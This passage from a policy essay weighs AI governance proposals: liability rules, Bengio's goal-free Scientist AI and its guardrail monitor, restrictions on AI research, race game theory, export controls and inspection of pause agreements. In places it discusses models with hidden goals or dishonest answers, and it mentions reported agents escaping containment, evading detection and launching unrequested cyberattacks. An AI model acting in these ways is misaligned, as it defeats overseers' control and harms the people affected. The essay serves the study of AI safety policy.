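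Aguirre would also change who pays for damage. Suppose a coding agent deletes a hospital's records. Under ordinary US law, the hospital would usually have to show that the developer was at fault. Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems with all three properties, so the hospital would only have to show that the agent caused the damage. The hospital could recover the full amount from any of the responsible companies. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

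Aguirre proposes three safe harbours that would return a developer to ordinary liability. The first is for systems that are weak, narrow or passive. Any one of these is enough, but the developer would have to submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor. The second covers systems that are provably safe or carry negligible risk. The third requires only a credible estimate that the system uses no more than a tenth of the computing power his caps allow. Like any fixed compute limit, this is easy to check but gets weaker every year.

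Strict liability gives a company a reason to sell a passive tool when the tool is nearly as profitable as an agent. It does much less to prevent catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wants to build AI that is broad and extremely able but has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. They divide agency into three parts:

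- affordances, the actions a system can take
- goal-directedness, its tendency to prefer some outcomes and pursue them
- intelligence, its knowledge and its capacity to reason with it

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" claims that an AI poses most of the risks of losing control only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act. A narrow system has limited intelligence. Scientist AI, which the paper proposes, would have no goals, and its only action would be to state a probability.

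Bengio and his co-authors think that pre-training on human text can give a model human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for answers people approve of teaches it to influence them. Their design therefore changes both stages of training.

If a builder has written that a bridge is safe, Scientist AI would record as fact only that the builder wrote this on a certain date, and would treat the bridge's safety as unknown. It would consider explanations such as that the bridge is safe and the builder honest, or that it is unsafe and the builder has a reason to lie. Inspection measurements would make some explanations more likely than others. The system would answer questions about the bridge by combining the explanations, weighted by their probabilities. An AI that imitates people would be more likely to repeat what people usually say about bridges.

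Before processing any data, the system assigns higher probabilities to shorter explanations. Each extra bit needed to write an explanation down halves its starting probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. Bengio and his co-authors expect this to lower the probability of explanations that include hidden goals, since those goals take extra bits to describe.

Training never rewards the system for what happens after it answers. The system learns only to explain a fixed set of data, and it keeps no memory between questions. A forecast can still affect events, as when a prediction of a bank run causes one. The 2025 plan would address this by asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

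Separate software, which people can inspect, decides whether to release each answer. It compares the system's estimates of how likely a specified harm would be with and without the answer's release. The software withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the natural logarithm of the odds of harm by a set threshold or more. For example, raising the chance of a disaster from one in a million to two in a million is a rise of about 0.69. The same check could block dangerous actions by other companies' agents.

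### What LawZero has shown so far

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Its most detailed result so far is a mathematical argument, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that hides dangers.

They group all the predictors that training could produce by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*.

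If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion, the limit would be 100% and the theorem would rule nothing out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. Researchers could show that a proposed *R* is too low by finding dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that *R* was correct.

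The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. The paper gives the example of a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users severely, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000. The paper offers this figure only as an illustration and doesn't assume independence. A single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 mistakes, in which case the share might be close to 1%.

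They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for causing harm. That is a good reason to expect a predictor to have fewer hidden goals than a model trained on rewards, but it doesn't give a value for *C*.

The theorem also leaves several dangers out:

- The data may not reveal a hazard, and then even an ideal predictor would underestimate it.
- Small risks can add up. If a thousand answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, and a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%.
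- People may misuse honest answers, or build unsafe agents on top of the predictor.

The predictor's answers may also not match what it has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes). Developers can't see a model's beliefs, so they can only reward answers they know to be true. A model trained this way may still be dishonest in situations unlike its training, such as when developers ask questions they can't answer themselves, which is where they most need its help.

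Scientist AI has a partial defence. When it reasons at length, it has to state its explanations in ordinary language, and those statements feed into its final answer, so a false explanation should make its predictions worse. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might still hold beliefs it never puts into words, but they reply that it could do great harm with them only by misjudging many dangers in a coordinated way. This argument again depends on *R* and *C*.

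The paper leaves experiments to future work. LawZero was still building the system in November, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). It had raised $40 million from philanthropists, and in July it announced that Nvidia had donated computing power (LawZero, 2026). It is also unclear whether the method works at the scale of frontier models. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the underlying techniques only on narrow subjects, with much smaller networks.

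LawZero's more modest immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The 2025 plan would make this guardrail by further training an existing frontier model. But the 2026 safety argument wouldn't cover a guardrail made that way, because the argument requires a predictor that doesn't start from such a model.

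Bengio also thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, and he wants the resources to train one at the scale of frontier models. A strict compute cap would need an exception to allow this. In an interview with CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he calls for a slowdown and wants companies to stop developing ever more capable AI, so he isn't presenting the design as a reason to let the rest of the industry carry on.

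### Restricting AI research and encouraging other abilities

The philosopher William MacAskill would restrict AI systems' ability to do AI research rather than their autonomy. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note he describes as work in progress, he considers this ability the most worrying because it could start the feedback loop that turns manageable systems into superintelligence very quickly.

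Under MacAskill's proposal, an international project would have a monopoly on large training runs meant to produce AI that can do a meaningful part of AI research or chip design, or create other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes. They might need a permit for each run, or the law might only forbid them to produce the restricted abilities. MacAskill considers permits more restrictive but less risky.

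Governments would also pay for abilities that help people cope with rapid change. His examples include forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning, teaching and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could offer grants and prizes, promise in advance to buy systems that meet a set standard, or build them themselves. If a rival country developed better AI for negotiating treaties, everyone could benefit, which is rarely true when a rival develops better weapons.

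This is differential AI development, which means influencing the order in which AI systems gain abilities. It doesn't require every permitted system to be narrow, since an AI that advises on policy needs to know about economics, law, science and much else.

MacAskill admits that it may be hard to cover every dangerous ability and to stop outsiders from adding a forbidden one to a permitted model. A reader of the note also asked where the line around AI research would be drawn. MacAskill's answer to the general problem of defining what is forbidden is that the law punishes financial fraud without listing every form it can take. Since only a handful of companies train such large models, supervisors could work inside each one and test models during training.

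The comparison with fraud is limited because victims of fraud can usually show what they lost, whereas inspectors might have to find a forbidden ability before anyone had used it. AI research consists largely of programming, so a model that couldn't help with AI research would probably be a worse coding assistant for everyone else. Companies would therefore have a strong commercial reason to push against the limit.

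### Which part of the alignment problem remains

Each design avoids or postpones part of the problem of aligning a general agent.

| Design | What it avoids | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate narrow services | Giving a broadly able system goals that people can trust | Making each service do its task properly, and preventing harmful combinations |
| Aguirre's licences | Aligning general agents, for as long as authorities refuse to license them | The whole problem, as soon as a developer applies for a licence |
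| Scientist AI | Choosing goals for the predictor and making it keep to them | Getting honest answers, defining harm, and aligning any agent built on it |
| MacAskill's restriction | Aligning superintelligence soon, if the restriction prevents runaway progress | Aligning the agents that stay legal, and whatever the international project builds |

Defining harm is a smaller problem for Scientist AI than for an agent. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand an AI searching for loopholes would arguably solve alignment by itself. Their predictor only estimates whether the harm will happen, rather than trying to satisfy the definition, so an imperfect definition may be good enough to catch many dangerous answers.

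### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete AI systems built only to give information. Agents are more useful to customers, because work slows down when a person has to carry out every suggestion. They may also become more intelligent, since a system that chooses its own actions can decide which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think.

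Scientific AI has moved toward agents. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes systems that generate hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to start again. ARIA notes that these systems are often called AI Scientists. Despite the name, they are agents, which Bengio's design is meant to avoid. Even LawZero is now working on agentic extensions of its predictor, according to its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

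Bengio and colleagues accept that competition favours more autonomous AI and think only global coordination can change that. They hope agreement will be easier if countries can get many of AI's benefits from a safer design, which they call Scientist AI. They also argue that a system can be intelligent without being an agent. Scientist AI could estimate which experiment would remove the most uncertainty and leave people to run it. It could also spend longer on hard questions without any goal in the outside world.

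Gwern's argument is a strong reason not to rely on companies to choose tools over agents voluntarily. It is weaker against a law, because a law can make agents unprofitable or illegal. But the pressure to build agents would continue for as long as the law was in force, and any country that ignored the law would have the more useful product.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user could ask a predictor what a skilled agent would do next to reach a goal, have a short program carry out the answer, and include the result in the next question. Repeating this produces an agent, even though the predictor has no goal and no memory. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger and propose having a second copy of Scientist AI check questions and answers for harm, but they say technical measures are not enough without laws and international treaties.

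The second copy helps only while the developer controls the system, because anyone who stole the weights could leave it out. The resulting agent would at least pursue a goal that a person had chosen, so a hidden goal inside the predictor might be less worrying. But that person could choose a terrible goal, or an innocent one that has terrible consequences when an AI pursues it single-mindedly.

If a short program can make Scientist AI act, Scientist AI has strong autonomy under Aguirre's definition and would need the same licence as a general agent. A law could instead classify the complete product, including its guardrails and restrictions. That would allow Scientist AI, but it would also let a company sell a chatbot that customers could quickly turn into an agent.

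### Dangerous narrow systems

Narrow AI systems can be dangerous too. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of them, and producing a weapon takes much more than a formula.

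Under Aguirre's rules, a specialised biological model would count as strong in ability alone. It would face no training requirements and could qualify for the safe harbour for narrow systems, though authorities could still demand a safety case before release if they judged the risk high enough. MacAskill would restrict AI for engineering pathogens, but only in large training runs. That might leave out specialised biological models, which may need far less computing power than a chatbot.

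Restricting AI to narrow systems protects mainly against an AI that acts on its own goals. Even this protection is incomplete, since Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow agents might collude. To prevent misuse, a government would need separate rules for dangerous subjects, such as checks on who may use a biological design tool. A hacking tool needs such rules too, even if it can do nothing else.

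### Whether narrow systems can be good enough

Today's models may be capable partly because their training is so broad. A model trained on almost everything people have written can apply a method from one field to another and interpret a badly worded request. If breadth does help, a ban on general systems would also limit how good AI could get at messy tasks such as legal advice.

Narrow systems do best when the task is well defined. AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself, which was possible because the rules of Go can be written exactly in code. AlphaFold could learn from a large store of protein structures that scientists had already measured. Office jobs don't have such exact rules, and most of the problems they involve have no recorded correct answers to learn from.

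Developers can also make a narrow system by distilling a general one, keeping only the skills needed for one task. This weakens the objection as long as there are general models to distil. But the narrow system then depends on the kind of AI the rule is meant to restrict, and distillation would no longer improve it if the general models stopped improving. Scientist AI avoids the objection because it stays broad, though LawZero still has to show that it can match today's models.

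### Products that are already on sale

Customers already use general agents such as GPT-6 Astra. Even on METR's lowest estimate, the older GPT-5.6 Sol has an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment, tried to avoid detection and launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for. A rule against general agents would have to deal with products like these, and Aguirre's tiers list no exemption for them.

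A government could make companies withdraw general agents. Companies could keep the models but would have to disable the software that lets them act alone, for example by requiring a person to approve every action. Suppose a task takes a person 11 hours and an agent 200 actions. At 30 seconds per action, checking takes 100 minutes and the person still saves more than nine hours. At five minutes per action, checking takes nearly 17 hours, longer than doing the work by hand. Customers would be tempted to save time by approving actions without reading them, which would leave the agents effectively unsupervised.

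A government could instead freeze agents at their present level and let narrow systems improve. Customers could keep using existing agents, but so could anyone who uses them for harm. A freeze would also face the same measurement problems as any other capability ceiling.

The evidence on what would be lost by withdrawing general agents comes largely from companies that sell AI products. In OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), Kevin Weil, who runs the company's science division, says more researchers are using its reasoning systems to make progress on open problems and interpret complex data. Some of that use would continue, since scientists could still put questions to a passive chatbot. Work that agents do alone would stop, including safety research like the project Fist and Khan cite, in which Anthropic's models did better than two human researchers.

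A ban on general agents would still allow narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold's success doesn't show that narrow systems could replace general ones in most other work, because few fields have such a clearly defined problem and so much good data.

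## How the measures hold up between rival companies and rival countries

A country that barred general agents while a rival kept building them would lose the more useful product and still face the danger. The same is true of a cap, a pause or a ceiling. Carlsmith uses a simple example to show when holding back still makes sense.

### When waiting pays

Two countries could each build superintelligence. If yours builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival does, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, researchers have more time and the chance falls to 10%.

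To compare the choices, count a surviving world led by your country as 1, one led by the rival as 0.2, one in which the two share power as *s*, and extinction as 0. Assume also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. These values are invented. With *s* at 0.75, your country can expect:

| | The rival waits | The rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You wait | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.29 |

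If the rival waits, waiting is worth 0.9 × *s* and rushing is worth 0.5, so waiting is better when *s* is above about 0.56. If the rival rushes, rushing is better.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either could leave and catch a hare alone. Each wants to stay if the other stays. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. This example is a prisoner's dilemma when *s* is between about 0.32 and 0.56. Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma.

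A country's best choice may be the same whatever its rival does. Suppose a government believes that the risk of extinction is 1% whatever anyone does, and that it would win a race. If it values racing at 0.99 and sharing power at 0.74, it would race even if it knew the rival would wait, and it would refuse a treaty. Now suppose instead that if both countries rushed, both would build a superintelligence, and either one could independently cause extinction, for a total risk of 80%. A country that valued a world led by its rival at 0.5 would then do better to wait, even while the rival rushed.

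In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Waiting is better only if the rival is at least 55% likely to wait when *s* is 0.75, or at least 84% likely when *s* is 0.6. Two countries that both want to wait may therefore race if each expects the other to race.

### Companies that hold back alone

Carlsmith describes two ways a developer can hold back alone. It can burn its lead, which means using the time its lead gives it to work on safety, or it can drop out of the race and fall behind.

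Even a leading company could pause only briefly before its rivals caught up. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Rodriguez expects that a company pausing alone will lose more ground in the future than it would now. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI did all its research, the rival might make as much progress in that month as it would in several months at today's speed. *Pause For Thought* points out that the companies most likely to hold back, and so to lose ground, are those that care most about safety.

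The companies could instead slow down together. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that each company delay its next major release by two weeks, then lengthen the delay by two weeks with every release until it reaches an agreed maximum, such as 12 weeks. A company would reach that maximum at its sixth release, after 42 weeks of delay. If one company broke the agreement, the others could shorten their delays. Everyone can see when a model comes out, so the agreement would need little inspection. But a company could use its unreleased model to build the next one, and the delay might then hold up customers more than research.

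### Whether to stop whatever others do

Some people think developers should stop even if their rivals carry on. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls this SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") and opposes it in his essay "Against SURA". By his definition, its supporters want companies worried about alignment to stop, worried employees of AI companies to quit, and worried countries to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, all regardless of what anyone else does.

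Alexander supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. According to a summary by Zvi Mowshowitz, he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival lies in the cases where no pause is agreed and careful developers muddle through. SURA would remove the careful people from the companies in those cases. He would rather campaign for a pause while preparing for its failure.

Mowshowitz agrees with preparing for both and calls it Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would build it anyway. He also thinks resignations help a pause by drawing attention to the danger. There is some evidence for this in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, where Alberto Romero credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream.

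Commentators also disagree about what a careful leader could achieve alone. Alexander thinks a very good version of the plan without a global pause has at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz doubts that the companies would carry out such a plan well, even if it could work in principle.

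On Carlsmith's figures, the risk of extinction would rise from 50% to 60% if a developer that was certain to finish first dropped out. If its decision also had a chance *q* of persuading everyone else to stop, the risk would be 60% − 50% × *q*, so dropping out would reduce the risk only if *q* was above 20%. For a developer with a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the threshold would be about 7%. For one that was no safer than its rivals, any chance of persuading them would be enough. Alexander's case is therefore strongest for a developer that is both well ahead and much safer than the others. Mowshowitz's moral objection doesn't depend on these figures, because it would apply even if stopping persuaded nobody.

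### National law and the lead over China

If a law binds every company in a country, no company loses ground to domestic rivals by being careful. Carlsmith is more hopeful about such laws than about international agreements, though still fairly pessimistic overall. He argues that solving this kind of problem is an ordinary job of the state. He would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party certified that it met clear safety standards. But the law wouldn't bind foreign companies, so the time it could gain depends on the country's lead over other countries.

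The AI Futures Project puts China four to eight months behind the United States, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and adopting American methods, and a US halt would leave fewer new models and methods to copy. ChinaTalk compares China to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. It cites an IFP estimate that the leading US companies' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power should give them a 13-month lead, and that distillation lets China make up about half of that lead.

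Gan gives a formula for the catch-up time. Suppose the country behind closes the gap *G* in two ways: its own research closes a fixed amount *a* each month, and copying closes a fraction *δ* of whatever gap remains. Once the leader stops, the other country catches up in

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.

Copying helps less as the gap narrows, so the last part of the catch-up is the slowest. If a six-month lead takes 12 months to close, copying must account for about 80% of the progress at the start. Gan infers this share from the catch-up time, which is only the AI Futures Project's judgement.

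ChinaTalk expects US limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the US lead over China, but probably not eliminate it. It expects delays to public releases to shrink it less, because Chinese companies would also wait longer for models to copy. The AI Futures Project hopes that China might adopt similar rules voluntarily. If it didn't, the United States could speed up again once China came close. The United States might not lose much by slowing down anyway, since its companies' security is too poor to stop a determined government from stealing their models. If a company developed faster, China might steal its more capable system almost as soon as it was finished.

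Which rule a country adopts alone also matters. In Gan's model, two countries race through the transition from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan then tests what happens when only the leader slows down. The outcome depends on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes the transition, perhaps because it can then prevent a catastrophe elsewhere, or continues until both have finished.

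| Leader's policy while the other country races | Risk of catastrophe if the danger ends with the first to finish | Risk if both carry on to the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with continued safety research | 29% | 94% |

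The second and third policies make the leader's own development safer but can raise the total risk. They slow the leader mainly near the end of the transition, so the other country draws close just as AI becomes most dangerous. Gan assumes that the other country learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. The AI Futures Project has good reasons for preferring to add time at high capability, but they are weaker if a less careful rival is racing. The percentages are all illustrative, but the last column suggests that slowing one country alone may achieve little if nothing restrains the other afterwards.

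### Export controls and the replies from Washington and Beijing

Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead over China by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to the country, cutting off Chinese remote access to data centres, protecting model weights and secret methods, and acting more strongly against distillation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Mowshowitz lists the three bills he supports as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei argues that US companies could be more careful if their lead were safer.

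In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15, and slowing China's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Controls of this strength would gain a few months, well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, according to IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down*.

Nobody knows how well the controls on copying will work. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that its defences, which include hiding its models' reasoning, cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them, and a customer who uses a model to write software can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes. Better defences would also make China's progress less dependent on the United States, so a later US slowdown would do less to slow China.

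Export controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reported that China has said it fears US calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it catching up. Amodei has acknowledged the tension. In the stag hunt, a Chinese government that expected to stay behind permanently would value the shared outcome less and have less reason to wait.

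The first public replies were hostile. Romero reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to Romero, Xi Jinping called Amodei's appeal a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. InfoCom reports that Trump has also argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up.

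AI legislation in Congress had largely stalled by the end of November, but Democrats take control of both houses in January and their leaders want a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The White House could still resist a bill.

Governments don't always say in public what they would accept in a negotiation. But if these statements reflect their real beliefs, neither government yet thinks the danger is large enough to make this a stag hunt.

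### What an inspector has to see

A rival's promise to wait is worth more if someone can check it. The measures differ greatly in what an inspector needs to see.

| Measure | What the inspector needs to see | How someone might hide a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer gaps between releases | Release dates | Keep using a new model internally |
| Compute cap | Chips, and the size and history of training runs | Use undeclared chips |
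| Minimum shares of computing power | What each group of chips is doing | Present research as work for customers |
| Conditional pause | Test results for the newest model | Withhold the model or make it underperform |
| Capability ceiling | Test results, including for groups of copies | Add abilities after the tests |
| Waiting period | Which staff use which model, and for what | Present capability research as safety research |
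| Narrow AI only | The breadth and purpose of each system | Sell a general model for one approved task |
| Full halt | Chips, training runs and research | Move researchers to a secret project |

Apart from release dates, chips are the easiest of these to inspect, because a large cluster is a physical object that uses a lot of electricity. A system's purpose is the hardest to inspect, because the same chips can train a medical tool or a general agent, and the inspector may have to examine the finished model to tell which it is.

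Within one country, the AI Futures Project thinks auditors embedded in the companies would be enough, backed by a government that can punish cheating. Software could also report what the chips are doing, and a company couldn't falsify the reports without physically tampering with its own data centre. A government might well tamper with its data centres, so an international agreement would need tougher hardware, such as devices that measure the traffic on network cables. The two countries would also have to agree on the auditors and look for undeclared chips.

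Test results are especially hard to share between countries. To check a threshold for hacking, a foreign inspector would have to learn how well a country's best model can hack, which its government may regard as a military secret. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. For this reason, compute caps suit an agreement between rivals better than capability thresholds do, even though computing power is a less reliable indicator of how dangerous a model is.

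If two countries wanted to stop before the inspection system existed, they would need a cruder method. The AI Futures Project suggests that each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. Carlsmith mentions a more permanent safeguard, in which countries build data centres that the other side could easily attack if cooperation breaks down.

### How the time to answer a breakout shrinks

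An agreement to pause also has to hold up as computing power grows. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that chips double every six months during the pause and that quadrupling the chips doubles the speed of research. The speed of a secret programme, or breakout, would therefore double with each year that the country behind waited to start it, and the programme would need less time to overtake the paused leader.

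The other country's defence is to find the secret programme in time and restart its own. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and nobody answers in time, and 1.0 if both end up racing. Cheating is a bad bet if the chance of detection in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to search harder to keep the chance of detection at 32%, which increases the burden of inspection. Neither country will accept a burden greater than 1.5, which is what it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

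| Months into the pause | Time the country behind needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months. From then on, neither country would choose to continue, although the visible gap between them hasn't changed. Even before then, inspection at the minimum level would miss about two out of three breakouts. It would make cheating unattractive but wouldn't reliably stop a government that cheated anyway.

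The date depends on the details of the agreement:

- If inspection costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the countries never start.
- If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date moves forward to month 10.9.
- If both countries do equally good safety research and can verify it, the date moves back to month 25.5.
- If the country behind has as many chips as the leader and relies only on its own research, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement is possible at the original cost of inspection.

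The last result gives export controls a second use. A country with fewer chips takes longer to break out, so the controls may make an agreement easier to keep, even if they make it harder to sign.

Gan gives no simple verdict on whether a five-year pause like Plan A's could last, and says it would depend on cheaper inspection, faster responses and matched safety research. If the pause begins from the same point, a rough estimate from the model's equations is that the country behind could catch up in a little over a month near the end of the five years. For the pause to last that long, inspection would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. On the original terms, the pause would fail long before it was due to end.

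But the estimate depends on both countries doubling their chips every six months for five years, which would give each about a thousand times as many. Companies forbidden to train better models might buy fewer. If the stock doubled once a year, the time to respond would shrink about half as fast. Limiting chip production, or switching to chips that can't train models, could slow the decline much further. A five-year pause would therefore need some control over new chips as well as over the use of existing ones.

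Gan also assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country is tempted to cheat. In the example, a lone breakout has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If both governments put that chance above 34%, even a successful breakout would be worth less to them than compliance, so neither would want to cheat. Inspection would then only have to reassure each government about the other.

Very high risk, however, can make the leader's threat to race unbelievable. When Gan uses the risks from the wider scenario, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout. Its rival would know this and have no reason to fear being caught. Six months of safety research reduce the danger of a race enough to make the threat believable, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4 at the original cost of inspection.

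### How an agreement should end

A treaty also needs a way out for countries that have kept to it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly deal with countries that want to leave early.

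Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a cap on compute, which they could raise in steps. A good condition for raising the cap should reflect the real level of risk, be easy to verify, leave governments some control and, if possible, have worked in an earlier treaty. No single condition does well on all four criteria.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Advantage | Weakness |
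| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute it | Developers can prepare to race as soon as it arrives |
| Approval by a council of experts | It can take account of safety research | Governments may weigh the risks differently |
| Few harmful incidents | Countries can count them | Someone could cause incidents to keep the limits, and safe weak models say little about stronger ones |
| A single international AI project | It would end the race between developers | It needs unprecedented cooperation |

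Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the governments couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This lets researchers learn from the pause before anyone sets the standard for ending it. But it also allows a government that wants to resume development to reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to lapse. Finke suggests that approval from a chosen group of signatories might be enough, which would make a veto harder. Plan A avoids the problem by continuing its pause until the conditions are met, though an impatient country could still withdraw.

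A country could also leave Finke's agreement early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. The event Finke has in mind is a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to compete. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If no outside country could acquire enough chips, Finke would leave the clause out, because such clauses have a mixed record. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the treaty that limited missile defences. North Korea used another in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many of the remaining members still don't recognise its departure.

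A notice period helps only when a country leaves openly. If a country breaks out in secret, the others still have to detect this in the time that Gan's model describes.

### Stepping stones and substitutes

No government has agreed to a treaty like this, so a milder measure will probably come first. It could lead to a stricter one or become a substitute for it.

Amodei's September plan has three stages, according to IT Brew. First, outside evaluators enter the companies. Then companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies seek cooperation with authoritarian governments. Plan A begins with an international agreement, but the AI Futures Project has since suggested that it may be better to start with national rules and expand them. Early rules would set a precedent, give officials practice, and reduce the risk that a government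 planning to act later would change its mind or fail to notice when it was time.

The ozone treaties are a precedent for agreeing to limits in stages. The first, the Vienna Convention of 1985, contained no binding limits and mainly committed its members to research. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. But Finke points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI progress is exponential. A sequence that takes years may be too slow if AI can automate its own development before the last stage begins.

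A weak measure can also use up the political effort that a stronger one needs, which is part of the AI Futures Project's worry about badly run risk limits. Casar made a similar objection to Amodei's outline the day it appeared, arguing that slowing down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, Common Dreams reported. After passing a waiting period, many members of Congress may feel they have dealt with the problem.

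People can support the same measure for opposite reasons. Leicht subtitled a March essay "'Pausing AI' is bad policy and worse politics", yet in November he made a case in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* for preparing a sound way to control AI's speed. For someone with his views, a well-designed slowdown is a way to avoid a pause, whereas the AI Futures Project would support some of the same rules as preparation for one.

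Which of them is right will depend partly on whether the first measure leaves behind anything a stricter rule could use. A register of chips and a way to inspect training runs would be useful for a cap, a treaty or a full halt. Auditors would learn from a waiting period how to recognise AI research inside a company, which would help with later limits on automated research but wouldn't show where the chips are. Longer gaps between releases would leave little of use, because outsiders can already see release dates.

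Fist and Khan want the United States to take steps now that it would have little reason to regret if the danger proved exaggerated. Preparations for inspection nearly meet that standard, since they leave companies free to continue. But they also make a later halt more practical, so people who fear a halt have a reason to oppose the preparations too.
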